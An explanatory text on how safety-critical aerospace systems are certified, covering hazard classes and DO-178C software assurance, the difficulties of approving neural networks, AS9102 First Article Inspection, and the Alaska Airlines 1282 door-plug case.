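# Certifying AI in Aerospace and Energy: Qualification, First Article Inspection and Regulatory Approval

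## How safety-critical systems are classified and approved

In certification, a public authority decides whether a product whose failure could kill people is safe enough to enter service. In civil aviation the authority is an agency such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Nuclear regulators do the same job for reactors, while power grids, pipelines and chemical plants come under a looser mixture of law, industry standards and independent assessors. Authorities examine evidence from the first analysis of what could go wrong until the product leaves service, rather than relying only on tests of the finished product. Engineers developed this approach for metal, wiring and hand-written software. Companies now want approval for components that contain machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples.

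### Four questions and who answers them

The evidence must show that the design is safe, that the item as built matches the design, that the factory can keep producing items that match, and that the product stays safe in service. Showing one of these does not establish the others, because a factory can reproduce a faulty design perfectly or produce a cracked bracket from a sound one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its advisory guidance on system safety for airliners and other transport aircraft, links all four. Where the rules require a failure to be almost impossible, the applicant's evidence must hold for an aeroplane built to the approved design and operated and maintained by approved procedures.

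The applicant, the company seeking approval, does most of the work on the design. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the authority first establishes, in consultation with the applicant, which regulations and special conditions apply. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, its method for showing that it meets them. The applicant must show compliance, and the authority must find that the design complies before approving the type design, which consists of the drawings, specifications and software configuration that define the product.

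Inspectors decide whether a real item matches that definition. In a First Article Inspection (FAI), the manufacturer, or the supplier that made the part, checks an item from the first production run against the design. Separately, an inspector from the authority, or acting on its behalf, carries out a conformity inspection to confirm that the item on the test bench or in the aircraft matches the approved data. Repeatability depends on the factory's quality system, which the authority examines before it grants a production approval. Once aircraft are flying, operators maintain them, and the company that holds the design approval investigates and corrects faults under the authority's supervision.

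The same parties keep these duties when a component contains AI. Under the FAA's 2024 strategy document, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the designer is responsible for the system's performance. The agency also objects to calling AI a copilot because the term blurs who is responsible.

Copying a program onto a thousand computers introduces almost no variation, so a mistake in the design will be in every copy. Approval of software therefore focuses mainly on the design.

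### From hazard to required rigour

How much evidence a design needs depends on how severe its failure could be. Aviation engineers assess this in a functional hazard assessment, which they start early in the project and update as the design develops. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, ask what would happen if each one failed, and judge the effect on the aircraft, its crew and everyone else on board. Failure includes malfunction and unintended action as well as loss of the function. Including malfunction matters because a pilot who would turn to another instrument if a display went blank may not do so if it shows a plausible wrong reading.

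The assessment puts each failure condition into one of five classes, which are now the same in American and European rules. Europe already had the "hazardous" class, but the FAA did not add it to its regulations until its final rule of 27 August 2024, *System Safety Assessments*.

| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | A |
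| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

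The assurance level in the last column sets how much rigour the developers must apply. Nuclear regulators similarly grade systems by safety class, and the standards for process plants use safety integrity levels (SILs).

The average probability per flight hour of a failure condition is the number of times analysts expect it to occur over the life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a given hazardous condition would occur about six times over the life of that fleet. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of occurrences of a given catastrophic condition is 0.06, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as not anticipated to happen to any aircraft of the type.

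The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to British regulators and their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed roughly a tenth of them on aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

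10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

EASA gives the same explanation in the equipment chapter of its specifications for large aeroplanes, which opens with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and acknowledges that the figure of one hundred was arbitrary. The FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failures because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, but does not treat it as an accident-rate goal or as sufficient by itself. The agency does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Because data on component failures are rough, it may accept a result that misses the target by a factor of three.

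Two documents from the standards body SAE International set out a procedure for all this. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment done alongside it. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a non-binding memorandum, recognises the European counterpart of ARP4754B, dated December 2023, as an acceptable means of compliance for large aeroplanes and other products.

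The hazard assessment assigns every function an assurance level. The designers propose an architecture, and safety analysts test it on paper. They use fault trees to trace an unwanted event down to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis to trace the failure of an individual part up to its effects on the system. Each piece of hardware or software then receives its own assurance level, and EASA allows some credit at this stage for an architecture with independent parts. As the work proceeds, the developers check that the requirements are correct and complete (validation) and that the product meets them (verification). A final safety assessment examines the system as built.

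### Why software has no failure probability of its own

A hydraulic pump fails because it wears, and engineers can calculate a failure rate from the records of many pumps. Software, which does not wear, goes wrong when an input triggers a mistake that has been in the requirements, design or code from the start. Aviation engineers call the mistake an error and use the word "failure" for the loss or malfunction it may cause.

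At the strictest level, it is impractical to run the program long enough to find out how often such inputs arrive. A program that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would run for a billion hours, on average, before failing. That is about 114,000 years on one computer, or 114 years on a thousand computers running in parallel, all with inputs that match real flying. Testing every possible state of a complex program is also impractical, because nobody can list all the states or run that many tests.

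Authorities therefore accept a rigorous development process in place of a numerical probability. Commenting on a 2016 proposal to amend EASA's guidance, Airbus objected that assigning an assurance level is not a safety objective. EASA partially accepted the comment, but replied that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. For software, the standard DO-178C lists what developers must do at each level.

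In *AFE 87*, an industry study of machine learning with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain that the safety analysis contains no figure for software reliability. Analysts assume instead that work at the assigned level is enough to keep a design error from contributing to the hazard, so Level A is not a measurement of 10⁻⁹. Redman and colleagues find this assumption arguably justified for conventional software, because the established methods have been very effective at limiting design errors. That track record comes from programs that people wrote line by line from requirements, and it does not automatically extend to software made in another way.

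### A worked example

On an airliner, an altitude adviser recommends a fuel-saving cruising level to the crew. An elevator controller turns the pilot's stick movements into commands to the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down.

Suppose the altitude adviser recommends a poor altitude. The pilots compare it with the flight plan and the aircraft's performance limits, and they need clearance from air traffic control before they climb. At worst, they burn extra fuel and change the plan again later. The FAA gives a slight increase in workload, "such as routine flight plan changes", as an example of a minor effect. The analysts therefore classify the function as minor, which puts it at level D, and they need not calculate a probability. This classification depends on the crew reliably noticing a poor recommendation. If the recommendation went straight to the autopilot, or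 if the pilots had no other way to tell that the altitude was too high for the aircraft, the analysts would have to reclassify the function, probably in a more severe category.

If the elevator controller commands full nose-down shortly after take-off, the crew has no time to recover. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing is normally classified as catastrophic, so the function must meet level A and a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause the event.

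Engineers can meet such a target for hardware by combining parts. In one example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden fault has a 1/1,000 probability of being present and a further failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which together give 10⁻⁹ per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are. Two computers running the same program share every mistake in it, so one mistake can make both fail, which is called a common-cause failure. Because a second identical computer protects the aircraft against a failed chip but not against a programming error, approval depends heavily on how the developers produced the program.

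Neither classification depended on how the function works internally. The FAA makes a similar point about predictive windshear systems, which warn of sudden changes in the wind ahead. Their software may be complex, but the possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Analysts can therefore classify a function that contains machine learning much as they classify any other. Developers then have to show the rigour required for that class, which is harder.

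### What a trained model is

Engineers could build the altitude adviser in the conventional way, by writing down rules: for this aircraft mass, this temperature and this wind, recommend this level. To build it as a trained model, they collect data instead, perhaps the records of many thousands of real or simulated flights, each with its conditions and the level that would have been best. They also choose a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. A common choice is a neural network, which consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function f:

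output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

At the start, the weights and biases are arbitrary and the answers are useless. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the answers, and adjusts each weight and bias slightly to reduce it. It repeats this until the answers are good enough. Redman and colleagues recommend three separate sets of data: one for training, another to test the trained model on cases not used in training, and a third to check the final code on the computer that will run it. Using the finished model on new inputs is called inference and consists of ordinary arithmetic.

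The resulting network can be small or very large. One experimental collision-avoidance network that Redman and colleagues mention has five inputs, five outputs and 300 units in between, whereas a network for a simple image task may have more than 630,000 units. Engineers can read every parameter in either network, but they will not find a line that states the rule about wind.

Approval depends heavily on whether a model's parameters can still change after it enters service. In a frozen model, the structure, weights and biases are fixed, carry a version number, and can form part of the type design like any other software. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for it, although it says that the current software and hardware guidance is not. A model that learns in service keeps adjusting itself as it meets new data, so it may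 stop matching the approved design within days of an inspection. Redman and colleagues add that it might learn the wrong thing, and that pilots train on the assumption that a system behaves consistently.

The FAA regards systems that keep learning in operation as a research topic that may need new regulations. Operators of a frozen model can still benefit from experience, because engineers can record data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and put the new version through assurance before anyone installs it. The agency plans to gain experience first with functions whose failure would be minor. These include the altitude adviser but not the elevator controller.

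## How airborne software is approved, and where a trained model does not fit

Developers of the altitude adviser and the elevator controller would normally follow the same software standard, DO-178C, but at different levels. The American standards body RTCA issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA's guidance on airborne software, recognises the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. An applicant may use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

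DO-178C lists objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. Applicants who use the standard should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

| Level | Objectives | Of these, needing independence | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 or 33 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 or 21 | Statements and decisions |
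| C | 62 | 5 or 8 | Statements |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. Published counts of these objectives differ, and Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the higher figures for Levels A to C. Level E software has no objectives. The largest step is from D to C, where developers must start to produce evidence about the inside of the program, a requirement that matters a great deal for neural networks.

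### From the plan to the accomplishment summary

The applicant first writes a plan for software aspects of certification, setting out for the authority which objectives apply and how the team will meet them. The developers then write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. For example, it might have to warn the pilots when the aircraft is close to a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. The developers refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. If a design choice creates a requirement that does not follow from any higher-level one, the developers must pass this "derived" requirement to the safety analysts.

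Programmers turn the low-level requirements into source code, and a compiler translates that into the code the computer executes. There may be several correct ways to implement a requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a requirement to set x to twice y, which a programmer could write as 2 × y, y + y or y / 0.5. A reviewer can see that all three are right. The developers also record links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This traceability lets a reviewer find out why any line of code is there, or where any requirement is implemented.

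Testers write tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. After confirming that every requirement has tests, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not exist. Testers may not close the gap by writing a test from the code, because they would tend to take whatever the code does as the expected answer. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that requirements-based tests alone cannot rule out unintended functions, so the standard's drafters added coverage analysis.

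Configuration management continues throughout this work. The team identifies every version of the requirements, code and tests, controls changes to them, and archives everything needed to rebuild the software. Quality assurance staff check that the team follows its approved plans and that a software conformity review (covered in a later section) takes place. At the end, the applicant submits a software accomplishment summary, which describes how the finished software complies and lists the problems that remain open.

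### Three conditions, four tests

Level A adds a demanding form of structural coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that the flight-control software sounds a stall warning according to this rule:

warn if (A and B) or C

A is true when the main sensor reads above its limit, B when that sensor has passed its self-check, and C when a backup stall switch has tripped. Four tests are enough:

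| Test | A | B | C | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | false | true | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 show it for C.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the rule has "and". The warning would sound throughout normal flight, when the sensor is healthy and its reading is low. Level B requires decision coverage, which means only that the tests must make the decision come out true at least once and false at least once. A tester could achieve that with test 1 and a test in which all three conditions are false. The faulty code would pass both of those tests but fail test 2.

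A decision with n independent inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three inputs, that is four tests instead of eight. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while exhaustive testing would need about 69 billion and take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the Level A software of five airborne units contained about 20,000 logical expressions, of which roughly four-fifths had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

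### A neural network at the same steps

If the developers build the altitude adviser as a frozen neural network, they can still write a certification plan, and quality assurance staff can still check that the team follows it. Configuration management also applies, but the team must control the training data as strictly as the code, because a different data set would produce a different model.

Engineers can still write high-level requirements for this function, because they can calculate the best cruising level by conventional means and state how far a recommendation may depart from it. They would struggle to do the same for a camera system that looks for obstacles. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would be. In practice, developers collect thousands of labelled pictures, which serve in part as the requirements. Redman and colleagues consider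 a training set an inadequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the system will meet. Human reviewers may also miss problems, since changes to an image too slight for a person to see can make a network give a wrong answer.

Traceability fails at the low-level requirements. An engineer can list every weight in the altitude adviser, but cannot say which requirement a weight of 0.237 serves or whether 0.241 would be a mistake. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for networks, because neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices traceable to a requirement.

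One way around this is to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a paper that takes an image-recognition network through the Level C objectives, does this and counts the objective of developing low-level requirements as satisfied. It then relies on testing to show that the network complies with the high-level requirements. The wording of the standard may allow this, but a table of weights does not give a reviewer a readable account of the design to check before anyone runs a test, as low-level requirements do in conventional software.

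DO-178C also has a category for configuration tables and databases that engineers can change without changing the program. Putting a trained model's weights in this category helps with loading and version control, but not with showing that the weights are correct. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that developers may verify data in this category, called a "parameter data item," separately from the code, under certain conditions. They must still check that its values are correct as well as within range. A reviewer can look up the right values for a table of runway lengths, but no reference gives the right values for a model's weights.

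Structural coverage remains easy to measure but loses most of its meaning. The program that runs a network is typically a short loop that multiplies, adds and moves on to the next unit, so any input executes every line. The function applied to each sum often contains one decision, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. With hundreds of units, a single input usually produces sums of both kinds, which completes decision coverage. It also completes MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer likewise observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units to some degree, and that one test case can give 100% coverage.

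An engineer could replace the trained weights with random numbers and get much the same coverage report. In conventional software, behaving differently usually means executing a different path through the code, so an unexecuted path is a useful warning. A network's path hardly varies, because differences in its behaviour come from the numbers. *Runway Sign Classifier* excludes statement coverage of the network's code from its scope as unrepresentative, even though statement coverage is a Level C objective. An applicant who did the same would have to agree other evidence with the authority.

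Structural coverage was supposed to help rule out unintended functions, but neural networks can have them even with full coverage. Training specifies the right answer only for the training examples, yet the network will produce an answer for any other input, including one far outside the conditions the developers had in mind. The developers of the adviser, like conventional programmers, can write a check that rejects an impossible temperature, but a check for an unfamiliar kind of picture is much harder to write. A network can also fail within the expected conditions. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance network that always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, as intended, but failed to turn away from an incoming one at the minimum distance. Analysts found this fault, which full structural coverage would not have revealed, with a mathematical verification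 tool.

The last difficulty is that the model in the aircraft may differ from the one the developers trained. They train the model on powerful computers, often with programming languages and tools unsuited to avionics, and then convert it to run on a small embedded processor. The converted model may store each weight with fewer digits. If a unit adds 1,000 products and rounding shifts each one by up to 0.0005, the total can move by as much as 0.5. Most of these errors cancel out, but a developer who tested only the original model has no evidence that they do. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot establish whether the software item is faithful to the trained model by checking the item alone, so they must compare the two after integration.

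### The code that runs the network

The program around the weights fits DO-178C well. A low-level requirement can specify that the code multiply a given table of weights by a list of inputs, add the biases and replace negative results with zero. A reviewer can trace each line of code to that requirement, and a tester can compare the output with a separate calculation. Coverage analysis serves its original purpose here, since a line that never runs may be left over from something else. Timing is also easier to predict than in much conventional software because, as Redman and colleagues note, a network's computation time and memory use are constant.

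Some designers run networks on programmable chips instead of ordinary processors. These chips come under DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware, which RTCA published in 2000 and the FAA recognised in 2005. Hardware engineers use elemental analysis, a counterpart of structural coverage, to show that each part of the design implements a requirement. They can do this for the circuits that multiply and add, but tracing the weights to requirements is as hard for them as it is for programmers.

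Redman and colleagues recommend keeping the classical verification methods for the implementation but not relying on them alone for the model, because a program can implement a model correctly even when the model's weights are bad.

### Why Level D is different

Most of the objectives that a trained model has trouble meeting do not apply at Level D. Pothon explains that the previous edition, DO-178B, required Level D developers to produce low-level requirements and source code but hardly ever to verify them. DO-178C dropped both as required evidence, mainly so that manufacturers could use commercial software whose suppliers do not share the source code. EASA likewise leaves the source code and the design description out of the type design for Level D software. Cofer describes the result as a black box that developers test against its requirements, with no objective that concerns unintended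 function.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) goes through the Level D objectives and concludes that neither traceability nor the difficulty of verifying a model prevents a network from complying, provided that the developers follow the workflow it proposes. The conclusion is credible, but more because Level D requires so little than because of any progress in understanding networks. Even at this level, Cofer would ask for a description of the operational design domain, the training and verification data, and the basic architecture. Pothon points out that Level D developers must still be able to regenerate their software, which is hard to do without the source code. For a network, the archived records would include the weights and, if the team ever wants to repeat the training, the data.

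### The studies of 2020 and 2021

In AFE 87, an aviation industry study that the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) published in 2020, Redman and colleagues described most of these problems. After reviewing more than 150 papers, they found little research on safety assurance in the very large literature on machine learning. They concluded that machine learning removes the foundation of design assurance for the individual software item, and called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient". They also warned that designers may have to rethink the use of duplicate computers running the same software if confidence in that software falls. They asked standards bodies to write standards for curating data, training models, arguing that a model is safe, and using simulation as evidence.

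In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE published a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The committee compared existing software, hardware and system standards with a typical machine-learning project and outlined what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its main concerns, which include data-driven requirements, unintended behaviour, models that neither designers nor users can explain, and the difficulty of connecting a component with statistical performance to conventional systems that require definite answers.

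Both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns of the two studies, and the debate is now about remedies. EASA has published guidance on learning assurance, and the joint committee has been drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which adds a layer for machine learning and leaves DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote their paper, the committee planned a first edition for mid-2026 that would cover only Levels C and D, but it had not agreed on guidance for A or B. The FAA has agreed a means of compliance for a Level D network that recommends cruising altitudes, made by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Later sections cover these efforts.

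### Could authorities judge the behaviour alone?

Some engineers think the industry overstates the difference between neural networks and other software. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins argued on a panel at a business aviation convention that his company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". Ford said that pilots do not care whether a feature uses a neural network or conventional software. He also stressed that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input.

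This argument has considerable merit. Safety analysts already classify hazards without looking inside the component, and at Level D the authorities accept tests of behaviour as the main evidence. Ford's example, the cruising-altitude function, is at Level D, so it shows that the argument works where the standard already accepts it but provides little evidence about the higher levels.

From Level C upwards, DO-178C requires more than evidence of correct behaviour, even for conventional software. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and they rely on knowledge of the code to judge how much each test shows. If the code treats every altitude below 10,000 feet in the same way, a few well-chosen tests can represent all of them. A reviewer cannot identify such groups by reading a trained network. The network's repeatability lets an engineer reproduce a fault, but a correct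 answer for one input does not guarantee a correct answer for the next.

The FAA has some sympathy for the behavioural view. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft joint standard focuses on the development process and pays too little attention to the model installed in the aircraft. It still wants applicants to show how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Redman and colleagues considered a more general scheme, the FAA-sponsored Overarching Properties, in which an applicant would show that the intended behaviour is right, that the product delivers it, and that anything extra in the product is harmless. They thought the scheme suited machine learning, but did not expect it to make any of the three easier to prove.

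How far evidence of a network's behaviour can support its approval depends largely on the number of inputs. Cofer thinks developers could justify a simple network even at Level A if it has a few well-defined numerical inputs and they follow a full learning-assurance process. They would also have to show that it does nothing unintended, for instance by very dense testing or mathematical proof. Five inputs with 100 steps each give 10 billion combinations, which a computer running 10,000 tests a second would finish in under 12 days. The engineers would then need an argument about how the network behaves between the steps. A black-and-white camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

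## First Article Inspection and approval for production

Most of the evidence described so far concerns the design. A factory still has to build flight computers that match the design, load the right software into them, and keep doing so for years. To prepare, manufacturing quality engineers choose the machines and the order of operations for each part, decide how inspectors will measure the result, and find outside firms for work such as plating. The factory then uses this plan to make a first batch, and inspectors check one or more items from it in a First Article Inspection.

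Aerospace manufacturers commonly follow AS9102, a standard from the International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), an association of about 120 companies. The current edition is Revision C, and IAQG's *9102 Summary of Changes* (2023) describes the changes from Revision B. The European edition, which iTeh Standards sells as *Aerospace series* (2024), came out in March 2024. Its scope matches SAE's abstract for the American edition.

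### From the drawing to a signed report

The standard defines an FAI as planned, complete, independent and documented. Independence means that the machinist who bored a hole may not verify it. The inspector should also use different equipment from the machine that made the hole, because a machine that measures lengths wrongly could cut the hole in the wrong place and then measure it as correct. A prototype does not normally count as a first article, because the inspection is meant to test the process that will make all the later parts, and a skilled worker may have finished the prototype by hand.

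Planning starts before the first production run. Engineers number every requirement in the drawing or three-dimensional model, the specifications and the purchase order. They call this ballooning, and the numbers usually appear in circles on the drawing. They then decide when and how to check each numbered item. For example, someone has to measure a bore before a later step covers it with a pressed-in bushing. The engineers also choose instruments accurate enough for the tolerances and confirm that the customer has approved any outside source that needs approval.

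The inspectors record the results on three forms. Form 1 identifies the item by its part number and revision, drawing and drawing revision, work order and purchase order. If the item is an assembly, the form also lists its parts. Each part that needs an FAI has its own report, so a reviewer can follow the references from a landing gear leg down to a single forging.

Form 2 covers materials, special processes and functional tests. For each material or process, the manufacturer enters the specification, the supplier and the certificate number. For each functional test, it enters the test procedure number and the number of the report showing that the item passed.

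Form 3 accounts for every design characteristic. Sonaca NA's *AS9102 FAI Standard* (2025), an aerostructures company's guide for its plants and suppliers, gives the example of a flange that must be 0.75 inches high, plus or minus 0.01. The inspector enters the measured height in inches. For a feature that repeats, such as a set of identical holes, the inspector may enter only the smallest and largest measurements, but any hole outside the tolerance needs its own entry.

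Suppose the flange measures 0.765 inches. The inspector records the result and answers "yes" on Form 1 when asked whether the report contains a documented nonconformance. In Revision B, the form asked whether the FAI was complete. Ferris (2022), a member of the team that wrote the standard, explains in *Flight Worthy* that the team dropped this wording because it was ambiguous. After a nonconformance, the manufacturer must find and correct the cause, then repeat the inspection in full or in part until no nonconformances remain. The good measurements stay valid even if the manufacturer scraps the part, because they still show that the process can produce those features.

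One person signs Form 1 to show that they verified the report, and another signs to show that they reviewed and approved it. Sonaca NA requires the two signatures to come from different people. Revision C made the second signature compulsory and reduced the signatures to a single set for all three forms. A further box is for the customer's approval. The aviation authority does not sign the form but does its own conformity checks, which the next section covers.

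### When the inspection has to happen again

An FAI remains valid only while it represents the way the factory makes the part. Sonaca NA reproduces the clause that lists the events after which a manufacturer must evaluate whether to repeat the inspection in full or in part:

- a change to the design that affects the part's characteristics
- a change of manufacturing source, process, inspection method, tooling, material or location
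- a change to the numerical-control program that drives a machine tool, or its transfer to another medium
- a natural or man-made event that could harm the manufacturing process, such as a flood
- a corrective action needed to complete an earlier FAI
- a gap of two years in production, counted from the last production operation to the actual restart, for any characteristics that the gap may affect

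A team from several departments decides how much of the first article inspection (FAI) to repeat. A partial FAI covers only what has changed and names the earlier part and revision as its baseline. The manufacturer may use a partial FAI if everything unchanged conformed at the last inspection and still comes from the original process. For example, if a designer moves one hole by two millimetres, the inspector measures the hole again but does not need new evidence about the alloy.

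Under Revision B, the criterion was whether a change could affect the part's form, fit or function. Revision C replaced this with whether the change invalidates the earlier results or introduces something they do not represent. For example, a new numerical-control program may cut the same shape along a different path. The drawing stays the same, but the earlier measurements were taken on a part made with the old program.

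### What a good first article leaves unproved

An FAI assesses the production process by examining a product. The standard states that this is not product acceptance, and an FAI gives no assurance that any particular item is fit to deliver. An item without an FAI may still conform. The manufacturer has to accept each delivered item separately, using the inspections and tests its quality system specifies.

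Inspecting a single good part also reveals little about variation. Suppose the first flange measures 0.756 inches and passes inspection against an upper limit of 0.760. If the process averages 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the limit is one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% of the flanges will be too tall.

AS9145, an IAQG standard from 2016, places the FAI within a longer programme. Its first part, advanced product quality planning, has five phases: early planning, product design, process design, validation and series production. Its second part, the production part approval process, defines the file that a supplier gives the customer before full production. This file includes the FAI report, an analysis of how the process could go wrong, a control plan for preventing it, and a study of how much the measuring instruments vary. It also includes capability studies,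 which estimate the variation between parts, since this can't be measured by inspecting a single part.

Under AS9145, the customer approves the part for production. The authority grants production approval in the legal sense, which covers the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the United States, that system must include control of suppliers, manufacturing processes, inspections, nonconforming items and records. It must also deal with quality escapes, products that leave the system without matching their approved design.

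Many companies build their quality systems on AS9100, which adds aerospace requirements to the general quality standard ISO 9001. The IAQG is revising AS9100 and will rename it IA9100, but the schedule has slipped several times. Plante's NASA article, *Status of the Development of IA9100, Quality Management Systems*, reports that the group first aimed for 2024 and then for the last quarter of 2026. In September 2025, the certification body Amtivo expected a limited revision within months, still based on the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 (*Upcoming Updates to Aerospace Standards*, 2025). The IAQG (2025) has since described a full revision tied to the new ISO 9001, with publication planned for the first quarter of 2027. ISO published the new ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). A month earlier, Quality Austria's *What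 Aviation Suppliers Need to Know Now* (2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the date for IA9100. Until IA9100 is published, companies work to AS9100 Revision D, from 2016.

Plante lists advanced product quality planning among the topics proposed for the revision. Some American reviewers objected that the draft touched on such topics without citing the detailed standards that already cover them.

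### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came off the left side of the cabin. The plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concluded that the four bolts that should have held the plug down were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

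The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had installed the bolts, and the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug and opened a nonconformance record. On 6 September, a Spirit contractor signed off the rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector found the old ones still in place, painted over. The contractor had mistaken the aircraft for another. Up to this point, the records were good enough for Boeing to catch a false entry.

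To reach the rivets, somebody had to remove the bolts and open the plug. Boeing's procedure required a removal record that listed the steps for restoring the plug, and an inspector had to sign for those steps. A log entry of 17 September included a reminder to write the record before any removal. By late morning on 18 September the plug was open, but nobody had created the record. The one team member with experience of opening these plugs was on leave.

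Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph taken that evening shows three of the four bolt positions empty; the fourth is hidden. On 20 September, an inspector signed off the work order after checking that all the rivet steps had signatures. She did not look at the aircraft, and the paperwork had no record that anyone had opened the plug. On later flights, the plug moved upwards a fraction of an inch at a time until it came free.

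A first article inspection could not have caught this fault because it arose during a repair to a single aircraft. The design included the bolts, and workers installed them in the normal process. Only a record for that aircraft could have prompted someone to check. The investigators could not establish who had opened or closed the plug.

The missing record reflected wider problems at Boeing as well as one worker's lapse. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years, and it featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. The NTSB included Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight in the probable cause and cited the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. Still, Boeing's staff had documented the opening or removal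 of a door plug 62 times since 2018, so the procedure could work when people familiar with it were available.

### Software in a hardware inspection

AS9102 does not apply to deliverable software unless a contract requires it. Deliverable software here means programs or firmware that form part of an aircraft's type design, whether a supplier builds them into a unit or someone loads them later. The manufacturer must still list an assembly's deliverable software in the index of part numbers on Form 1.

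Revision C adds a requirement for manufacturers to verify, at the planning stage, that the revision of any embedded or deliverable software matches the one required by the parts list, drawing, specification or purchase order. The instructions for Form 3 now also cover recording software as a requirement. Ferris expects the revision check to reduce the number of products that leave a factory in the wrong configuration. The check does not assess the quality of the software.

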